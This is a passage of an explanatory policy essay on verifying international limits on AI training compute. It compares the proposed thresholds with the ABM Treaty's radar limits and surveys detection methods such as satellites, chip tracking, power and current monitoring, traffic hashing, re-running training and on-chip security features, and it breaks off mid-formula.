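Satellites could check compliance with the ABM Treaty largely because its most important limits applied to radars. A missile defence needed radars, and they were large, slow to build and usually hard to mistake for anything else. A limit on training compute could be verified in the same way only if training runs also need something large, slow to build and hard to mistake for anything else. Whether they do depends mainly on the size of run that an agreement forbids.

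### The thresholds in the proposals

Governments already write compute thresholds into law, though so far only to decide which developers have extra duties. Rahman (2026) explains in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and that California requires transparency and incident reports from developers who train models with more than 10^26. From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order also required developers to report runs above 10^26.

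The international proposals would forbid training runs above a certain size. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026. Four concentrate on verification and do not specify the limit. The other four, all from 2025, are the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

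| Proposal | Forbidden training run (FLOP) | Forbidden post-training (FLOP) | Forbidden data centre (FLOP/s) | Training run needing a licence or monitoring (FLOP) | Data centre needing a licence or monitoring (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher, Abecassis and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^23 | no figure | 10^22 | 16 H100 chips, about 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure |
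| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | no figure | 10^19 | 10^25 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | no figure | 10^20 | 10^25 | 10^18 |

(The H100 is an AI chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022. It performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, and the field uses it as a unit, so a newer chip may count as several "H100-equivalents".)

Proposed ceilings on a training run range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A ceiling of 10^27 would have allowed every model with a public estimate of its training compute, since the largest, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. A ceiling of 10^24 would have ruled out GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which took about twenty times that much by the estimate Rahman uses.

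Developers usually make a model in two stages, and a limit on total training compute counts the operations in both. Pre-training produces a general model from a huge body of text and other data, and post-training improves it at chosen tasks. A separate limit on post-training matters because a developer can start from an existing model. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 10^26 FLOP before an agreement came into force and uses another 5 × 10^23 FLOP to improve it. The additional compute is below the 10^24 ceiling that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose for a training run, but above their 10^23 ceiling for post-training. Miotti and colleagues cover such improvements without a numerical limit, by requiring a licence for changes that make a model more capable.

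A limit on the hardware's processing speed is the closest counterpart to the ABM Treaty's ceiling on a radar's power and antenna area, because an inspector can check it by counting chips, without learning what they compute. But a chip calculates faster when it stores each number in fewer bits, and developers increasingly train in these less precise formats. NVIDIA rates its current Rubin chip at 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 17.5 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers. An agreement would have to specify the format, or assign each type of chip a figure, as the ABM negotiators did for the American Missile Site Radar.

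### How large a forbidden run would be

Take a chip with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly an H100, and suppose that a real training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the chip performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per day

and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

A developer needs about 32,000 chips to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which includes a share of the power for servers and cooling, the cluster draws about 45 megawatts. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need about 320 chips and half a megawatt to finish in the same time.

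These numbers are lower for a current chip. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts each, so each chip draws more power than earlier ones but does far more computation with it. Every figure in the table assumes 90 days of training at 40 per cent of the chip's top speed. The 40 per cent is probably generous for 8-bit training, because a chip that calculates faster spends more of its time waiting for data.

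| Training run | Chip with 10^15 FLOP/s | Rubin, 16-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 chips, 0.5 MW | 80 chips, 0.2 MW | 18 chips, 0.05 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW | 800 chips, 2 MW | 180 chips, 0.5 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 chips, 45 MW | 8,000 chips, 20 MW | 1,800 chips, 4.6 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 chips, 450 MW | 80,000 chips, 200 MW | 18,000 chips, 46 MW |

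Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw about 10 megawatts or more, assuming nobody tries to hide them. An outsider could therefore notice the data centre used for a run of 10^27 FLOP, whichever chip it used. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be noticeable on the older chip and on Rubin with 16-bit numbers, but perhaps not on Rubin with 8-bit numbers. The data centre for a run of 10^25 FLOP or less would not stand out. A violator could also cut the power needed to a quarter by taking a year instead of 90 days.

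Only the largest training runs resemble missile radars in being easy to check from orbit, and many of the best models no longer need runs that large. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum post of 5 December 2026, relays a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and in many cases considerably less. A reply points out that the statement covers most of the Claude models released that year, and that the largest may well have used more. Even so, a compute ceiling high enough to be easy to check from orbit would leave much of the current frontier legal.

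Data centres are also quicker to build than radars. The United States began building a large missile-defence radar in Alaska in September 2017 and expected it to be ready for use in about 2022, according to Mostly Missile Defense's *New S-Band Missile Defense Radars in the Pacific* (2019). A Chinese company finished the first 120 megawatts of an AI campus in Inner Mongolia within a year, according to Linford's *China built an AI campus's first phase* (2026). With chips like the older one in the example, 120 megawatts could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks.

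The factory that makes the chips is a better match for the radar, at least in size and building time. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a factory for frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex for anyone to build in secret, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years. An agreement that controls the factories would therefore give long warning of any attempt to make chips outside it, but not about the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that already exist.

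### Ordinary uses

A data centre can train a forbidden model one day and answer customers' questions the next, using the same chips. This is the greatest difference from the radars, whose position and direction limited what they could do. It may also be impossible to tell from outside that a building is an AI data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use that much power around the clock.

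Most AI chips also have legitimate uses. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users and about half for research and development, which includes training. Epoch AI also estimates that the five leading American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. Verifying an agreement would therefore require monitoring many chips whose owners have no interest in frontier training.

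Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, conclude that AI is a poor fit for traditional arms control treaties, which cover capabilities that states can define, limit and monitor. They draw on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that restraint is harder when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when it is widespread in both the armed forces and the civilian economy, both of which are true of AI.

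Early-warning radars could also serve missile defence, so the ABM negotiators made new ones less useful for it by confining them to the border, facing outward. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a similar limit for chips. In a large training run, chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a model that answers questions in text needs to send very little out of the group of chips it runs on. An agreement could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with other chips in the building. The chips could still serve customers but would be inefficient in a large training run.

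They also suggest that each data centre account for its chips' time. Inspectors would then only have to establish that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden run, without classifying every computation. In the example above, a data centre with 40,000 of the older chips has 3.6 million chip-days in 90 days. If its owner can account for 90 per cent of them, 360,000 are left. That is far too few for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes 2.9 million chip-days, but more than enough for ten runs of 10^24 FLOP.

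Both ideas are reasonable answers to the objection, but they are less convenient to verify than the radar limits were. A satellite can confirm which way a radar faces, but somebody has to enter a data centre, or trust a device inside it, to confirm how its chips are connected.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

The ABM Treaty's radar ceiling could stay at the same number for thirty years because physics fixes how far a radar of a given power and antenna area can search. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI models with fewer operations, so the capability that a given amount of compute can produce keeps rising.

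Ho and colleagues estimated from 231 language models that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the same compute becomes about 2.7 times as effective each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites this estimate alongside a very similar one for image recognition, a halving every 9 months. The yearly gain is quite uncertain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates four to eight times from two families of Meta's models, with wide margins of error.

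If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 7 × 10^23 after five years, below the strictest proposed ceiling. At a factor of 1.8, close to the bottom of the range that Ho and colleagues consider plausible, it would take about 5 × 10^24. The estimates differ on how soon a threshold would become useless, but they all imply that negotiators would have to revise it over time.

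The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold over time, as Koopmanschap and Barten suggest. But lower thresholds would bring more developers and more buildings, including smaller ones, under the agreement. Epoch AI warns that at levels well below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, there could easily be four times as many published models as it projects. Governments would also have to agree to each reduction, or accept in advance a schedule based on a rate of progress that nobody can measure precisely.

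There is some evidence that a low threshold might weaken more slowly than a high one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gains came from two changes, which helped large runs much more than small ones. The first was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and the second was a better division of compute between model size and training data. Work by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years, but for a run of only 10^16 FLOP the gain could be as little as 20-fold.

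Even the strictest proposed ceiling would still allow large algorithmic gains. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, well below that ceiling, the move to the transformer alone improved efficiency by a factor of about 350. The evidence also suggests that progress comes in jumps rather than at a steady rate, which would make a schedule of reductions even harder to agree on.

Baker and colleagues point out that a model could be dangerous even if inspectors established beyond doubt that it was trained with fewer operations than the limit. The ABM negotiators had less reason to worry about this, since a radar below their limit could not search far enough to guide a nationwide defence.

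### Capability from outside pre-training

Since 2024, developers have made models much more capable through a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This produces "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that the best models' scores on an index combining many tests have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. The comparison is rough, because the leading reasoning models probably also had better pre-training. But the difference is large, and a threshold that counted only pre-training would leave out the reinforcement learning that caused it.

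Users can also get more from a finished model by letting it work longer or running many copies at once. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times. An agreement that forbids new training but lets people keep using existing models would not limit this growth.

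Distillation is a third way around a limit on pre-training. By training a new model on the output of a stronger one, a developer can get much of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models when it estimates how capability depends on compute, because the operations in a distilled model's final training run are a poor measure of the total compute behind it.

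Economic pressures have pushed developers in the same direction. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, attributes a pause in the growth of pre-training partly to a chip shortage and partly to the discovery of these cheaper ways to turn compute into performance.

Defenders of compute limits can reply that post-training and distillation use chips too, so an agreement could count the operations used in pre-training, in reinforcement learning (including failed attempts) and in generating any data the model learns from. Distillation also needs a stronger model to copy from, so a ban on large runs would limit how capable distilled models could become.

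That reply would be sound if the strongest models did not yet exist. But an agreement signed now would start with very capable models already in use, and the cheapest way to get a better one would be to improve or copy them. The ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training addresses this, but a run of that size takes only 32 of the older chips for 90 days. Reinforcement learning is also hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because most of the computation is a model answering questions. Only limiting use as well would address the compute that goes into using models.

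### Training over several sites

Large training runs have usually needed chips close together, but developers are loosening that requirement. Rahman describes a study for Epoch AI which concluded that a developer could link 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and use them as a single 10-gigawatt machine. Each data centre would be too large to hide, but a limit on individual sites would not necessarily limit the run.

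Smaller sites are the greater worry for verification. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes how separate contributors trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, the largest collaborative run of this kind at the time. Earlier efforts across continents had reached about 10 billion parameters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier, but warns that if they keep improving, outsiders could lose the ability to detect frontier runs within a decade.

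The ABM negotiators had a similar problem with mobile missile defences, and banned them. Nobody could ban internet connections between computers, so the main proposal is to track the chips instead. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because if inspectors know where every AI chip is, it matters less whether 10,000 of them are in one building or spread across a hundred.

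Rahman also finds that spreading a run over many small sites becomes much more expensive as the run grows, so dispersal threatens a ceiling of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP more than one of 10^27. Satellites also cannot check the low ceilings, so both problems get worse as an agreement becomes stricter.

### Limits on research

If better algorithms weaken a compute threshold, an agreement could try to stop people from finding them, as the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could tell whether others were complying, and leaves open exactly which research to forbid.

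The ABM negotiators did not restrict research until a prototype was ready for a field test. AI research has a rough equivalent, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and developers have to test them at scale to find out. A compute threshold would apply to some of those tests.

The earlier experiments are much harder to find. According to a study Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Eight H100s are more than most people own, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. A new algorithm can also be a few lines of code, which a researcher can memorise.

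Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, permanent auditors inside AI companies, sting operations, and AI systems that review a company's code. One of the more promising would check every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. Someone who secretly invented a better algorithm could not then use it on the largest clusters without revealing it. The check would not cover secret data centres.

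Verifiers would not have that many people to watch, because perhaps tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI, and most of them would probably obey a law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into such research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. However, AI systems already do a growing share of the research. If they come to do nearly all of it, a secret project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and few people will be involved who could reveal it to a journalist.

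Limits on research would also be far more intrusive than anything in the ABM Treaty. Scher acknowledges that a government could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. A state that refused to admit foreign inspectors to its missile sites would be unlikely to admit them to its universities, and many democracies would also object. Without some limit on research, though, the compute threshold has to keep falling, and compliance keeps getting harder to verify.

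### Weeks instead of years

How quickly a government could break a threshold set by an agreement depends on what it already has. A nationwide missile defence required many new radars. American officials judged in 1978 that even with the Soviet radars that could be built fastest, a single site would take about half a year to build and a nationwide system several years.

The data centres needed for very large AI training runs may already be built. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If half of them worked on one run at 40 per cent of top speed, they would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP a day, passing 10^26 in less than four days and 10^27 in about five weeks. A data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and at 40 per cent of top speed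 it could reach 10^27 alone in about six weeks.

Real runs would take longer, because chips are used less efficiently when so many share one task, and because developers do not usually devote all their chips to a single model. According to leaked figures reported by Transformer, training GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 chips of an older type. A run would still take weeks or months, but that time is shrinking as more computing power becomes available. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Since 2022, 72 per cent of new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, so an American violation could be considerably faster than a Chinese one.

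Suppose a forbidden run takes 90 days, and the other government needs 30 days to study the evidence, demand an explanation and decide what to do. It must then detect the run within the first 60 days. If inspectors visit every 30 days and have a 60 per cent chance of noticing the run on each visit, two visits give them a 1 − 0.4² = 84 per cent chance of catching it in time. If the run takes only 40 days, they must catch it in the first 10, and most runs would pass that point before an inspector visited. A dispute as long as the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar would last many times longer than either run.

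Negotiators could make large training runs take longer by limiting the hardware as well as its use. Under the ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s that Miotti and colleagues propose, a single data centre running at 40 per cent of its top speed would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Under Aguirre's ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s, it would need about nine and a half months. These limits would provide extra time, as the limits on missile defence radars did, provided that several data centres cannot work together on one run. They would also require the owners of the largest existing data centres to dismantle them, divide them up or leave many of their chips switched off.

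Setting the threshold for monitoring below the threshold for a ban also helps. If monitoring began at 10^25 FLOP and the ban at 10^27, a secret 90-day run to 10^27 would already be a violation after one per cent of its work, or about 22 hours. Verifiers would have the remaining 89 days to detect it, but only if they could tell what the chips were doing. Satellites that passed over every few weeks were enough to follow the construction of a radar. To detect a training run on chips already installed, verifiers would need almost continuous evidence from inside the building, and they would have to know about the building before the run began.

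## Methods for checking data centres and finding undeclared ones

A verifier has to check what declared data centres are computing and find any undeclared ones, and these tasks need different tools.

### Looking for buildings

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat, so its cooling equipment makes it recognisable from above. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how this changes with the data centre's size.

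| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from above | Sites with similar electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 data centres, plus factories and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | up to 30,000 data centres |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of other businesses |

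The cooling towers at a 10-megawatt data centre stand out because few buildings that small have them. The building covers only about 2,000 square metres, and in the United States 3 per cent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Infrared cameras can detect the heat from a data centre, but factories give off heat too.

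Electricity records can reveal an AI data centre whatever the building looks like, because it draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But the utility has to hand over the records, so this method needs the suspected country's cooperation. It also produces false leads from cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States alone has at least 137, some as large as 500 megawatts. And it misses small training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the example of BLOOM, an openly published language model from 2022, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, which is normal for a medium-sized business.

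All these figures assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government does its best to conceal a site, outsiders cannot be fully confident of finding 10,000 H100-equivalents, or even 100,000, although the larger number would be difficult to hide. This uncertainty matters because 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that satellites would probably not detect the heat from an undeclared underwater data centre except in shallow, calm water. Building one would be much more conspicuous. Only 14 to 17 countries have shipyards that can make full-sized submarines, the closest thing to the sealed hulls it would need, and the world has only about 60 cable-laying ships, whose movements others can track. Repairs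 would also be an obstacle, because technicians cannot easily reach a capsule on the seabed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely hiding places.

### Following the chips

A verifier can also start from the total supply of chips and trace where they went. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That number sets a rough upper limit on the size of a secret data centre, but the limit is high, since a million chips with the performance of an H100 could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in a month. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is.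 Epoch AI has located the buildings that hold about 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large ones.

If inspectors can track every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, no new chips can reach a secret site, so inspectors need to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts.

A registry needs a way to check that chips stay where they should. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a method based on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. A few dozen servers would be enough, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million over several years. The method could show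 that a chip is still in the right region, but not what it is computing. If a chip stops replying, it might be hidden or broken.

### Informants and intelligence agencies

Secret data centres need staff, who could report them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who knows about a site has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If 200 people know, the probability that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87 per cent. If 20 people know, it is 18 per cent. In reality the chances are not independent, because the same loyalty or fear may keep everyone at a site quiet. This is roughly why Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use but of unclear effectiveness.

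Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared data centres by combining informants' reports with intercepted communications, sales records and satellite images. Nobody can work out from public sources how small a data centre they could find. Other countries often cannot check the agencies' evidence, which is a drawback for an international agreement.

### Inspectors and chip counts

On-site inspection is the most mature method for checking a declared data centre. Inspectors can compare the chips with the registry, see how the chips are connected, and install tamper-proof cameras. Counting the chips also limits how much computation could have taken place. Ten thousand chips with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s each can do at most 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so they cannot have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time. A count rules out very little at a larger data centre.

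Inspectors could also monitor switched-off chips to confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the fallback if other methods leave too much doubt. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, reasonably argues in the forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause in training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better verification tools would let operators turn them back on. Those tools have to show what running chips are doing.

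### Power meters

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step. They calculate, then use less power while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Chips that answer users' questions have no such shared rhythm, because the mix of requests keeps changing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a single meter on a data centre's electricity supply could detect the rhythm of training.

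Their detector cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency. During training, one frequency stands out in nearly every piece, but it drifts as individual chips slow down or heat up. The detector therefore looks for the path from piece to piece that has the highest score:

score = (total strength along the path − number of frequency steps jumped) ÷ number of pieces

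Strength here is the natural logarithm of the ratio between a frequency's level and the typical level in its piece, so a frequency at 7.4 times the typical level has a strength of 2. The penalty for jumping stops the detector from stringing together random peaks. Engineers first used this technique in sonar, and physicists have since used it to search for gravitational waves.

Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm level so that 1 per cent of recordings without a large training run would exceed it. The detector caught at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them. A fairly basic meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second, since a longer average would smooth away the rhythm.

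All the recordings came from a computer model of a data centre. The part that simulates training draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise the part that simulates answering users, and they have not compared it with real recordings. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* pointed out that no published study had measured how often power monitoring raises false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues have since estimated this, but only for a simulated data centre.

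The most effective concealment that Kimpson and colleagues found hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute recordings. But a training run lasts for days or months, so a verifier can combine weak evidence from many recordings. An honest data centre would set off about three false alarms in a day's 288 recordings, while a run detected in only 8 per cent of recordings would set off about 23 alarms. Over a simulated day, a test that combined the recordings caught 87 per cent of the runs that used the most effective concealment, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. Nearly all the runs it missed set off so few extra alarms that this test would probably never have caught them.

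In an experiment with a small language model, hiding a training run also increased the compute needed to reach the same result, by 93 per cent for the most effective method and 267 per cent for another. The detector caught every run that used the second method within six simulated hours. If the increases are similar for large models, which nobody has tested, a run hidden by the most effective method would take about twice as long on the same chips, giving informants about twice as long to report it.

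A bigger limitation for a compute threshold is that the meter can detect the rhythm of a training run but cannot measure the run's size. If the operator is trying to deceive, total energy use gives only a loose bound on the amount of computation. The method is therefore better suited to a data centre that has promised not to train at all than to one that may train up to a limit. Some legitimate work, such as processing a large batch of documents, may also have a regular cycle and set off the alarm.

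### The current drawn by a single chip

Sensors closer to the chips pick up much more detail. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around a power cable of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded the current about 200,000 times a second for a total of 23.4 hours. In this scheme, the operator declares what the chip will do, and the verifier records examples of that work, which in this experiment was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. A program learns what the recordings look like and flags anything different. It needs no examples of forbidden training, and an operator who wanted to cheat would have to imitate the declared work closely.

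The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches of training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. On a test day it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a typical delay of three seconds. Earlier programs that learned from examples of training had reached 97 or 98 per cent overall, but one fell to 43 per cent against a disguise it had not seen. Kimpson did not test the new program against that disguise or against an operator who adjusts to the detector.

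There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate is uncertain. The data are consistent with as many as six false alarms an hour when the chip is generating text. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour in a data centre with 10,000 chips, so a verifier would have to combine the alarms or monitor only a sample of chips.

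The system also depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left some of the declared work out of them, one version of the monitor raised alarms almost constantly, which made the mistake obvious. Another version missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it seemed to work perfectly. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings, repeat them on several days, and regularly run known training to check that the monitor detects it.

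An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The program also flagged ordinary computing unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation but does not by itself show a violation.

### Recording network traffic as fingerprints

Another approach is to record what goes into and out of a data centre without revealing it. The main tool is a hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always produce the same hash and any change produces a different one, so a hash can identify the data. Nobody can practically work out the data from the hash.

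Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device on every data cable between an AI data centre and the outside world. It would work like this:

1. The device cleans the traffic of features that could carry hidden messages.
2. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only these to the verifier. The operator keeps the data.
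3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, where the verifier can have them checked without seeing them.
4. Computers at the facility confirm that the data match the hashes, then re-run the declared work to see whether it gives the same output.

The verifier can detect widespread misreporting from a small sample. If the operator has misreported one record in every 1,000 and the verifier checks 3,200 records, it will find at least one misreported record with probability 1 − 0.999^3200, or about 96 per cent, however much traffic there was.

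Each government would worry that the other had tampered with the device, so Cankaya and colleagues avoid any processor that both must trust. They add splitters that passively copy the light in an optical fibre, which lets each side watch the other's equipment. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the hashes are genuine.

The hashes show that an operator's records match what crossed the boundary. They do not rule out secret training inside, but they make it harder to get the resulting model out. Some leakage would remain, and in the worst case Cankaya and colleagues consider, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They think more exact re-running could prevent most of this leakage. Nobody has built the device yet, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team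 of engineers for a few months.

### Re-running samples of the work

Inspectors can also use re-running to check a declared training run. The developer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals, along with the code and the order of the training data, and gives the verifier a hash of each saved version. An inspector later picks two consecutive versions, repeats the declared steps from the first on a trusted computer, and compares the result with the second. If they match, that part of the training happened as declared.

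This is the only method here that directly tests an operator's account of a calculation. Once a verifier knows how much chip time the declared work needs, the operator cannot hide a secret run by overstating that time. According to Kimpson, this also lets power measurements set a much tighter upper limit on possible hidden computation.

Repeating even a small sample of the training may take a lot of compute. Suppose a developer saves 1,000 versions of the model during a run of 10^26 FLOP, and the inspector repeats ten of the intervals between them. That takes 10^24 FLOP, as much as the strictest proposed agreement would allow for an entire training run. The trusted computer would need 320 of the older chips for 90 days, and both governments would have to be satisfied that nobody could use it to steal the model.

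Repeating a calculation exactly is also difficult. Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer, and chips working in parallel do not always add in the same order. A verifier who tolerates small differences gives a dishonest operator some room to hide things. Cankaya and colleagues point to recent software that reproduces a model's answers exactly on the same hardware with the same settings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still lists proof of training among the methods that need more research.

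### Security features built into chips

The chips themselves could also provide evidence of how they are used. NVIDIA's H100 already has some of the necessary features, which protect customers' data in shared data centres. The factory builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software has a valid signature, and it can then produce a signed statement about the software it is running. It can also keep code and data in an isolated area that even the chip's owner cannot read. In principle, a developer could use these features to prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model.

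On the H100 generation, the isolation did not cover work spread over many chips, which includes every large training run, though NVIDIA planned to add this to later chips. The H100 also counts the operations it performs, but these counters are meant for finding faults and are not secure enough for a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes more secure designs. One adds a second processor in a tamper-proof case that monitors everything the AI chip does. Another spreads thousands of tiny circuits across the chip, each of which disables part of it when an authorised allowance of computation runs out. These circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

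Leading chip companies might need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. An agreement that started sooner would need other methods for the older chips.

Baker and colleagues think these features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any technical method, but warn that a government may not trust the supplier. Chinese officials would have to trust an American-designed chip's reports about a Chinese data centre, and American officials would have the same problem with a Chinese chip. If a chip can also disable itself, whoever controls the authorisation could shut down another country's computers.

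### The first hardware pilots

Engineers have started to test some of these methods on real equipment. The hardware company Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system that re-runs declared work. The system uses one rack of H200 chips and combines network taps with a method for checking a model's answers when they don't reproduce exactly. Amodo also provided the chip and equipment for Kimpson's measurements. The start-up Lucid Computing is running a test site with H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods, has authority over the test plan, and publishes its results even when a method fails.

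Lucid's arrangement is especially useful because a method tested only by its inventors has not faced a determined opponent. But these tests are on racks, and an agreement would have to cover data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips. Amodo is also describing its own and its partner's work, and has not yet given results. In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that operators could probably get around both the chip-based methods and the external devices until research made substantial progress. The pilots are part of that research, but so far the methods that rely on people are closer to ready.

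### Transparency and security

Even a method that works perfectly may be unacceptable if it reveals too much. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to give each side enough information to detect cheating, but the same information may help that side in a conflict. Inspectors who confirm that a base contains no forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it.

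They set this out in a model where one state may arm and the other monitors it. Leaving out the discount they apply to the future, the arming state will keep an agreement if

[p + m(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

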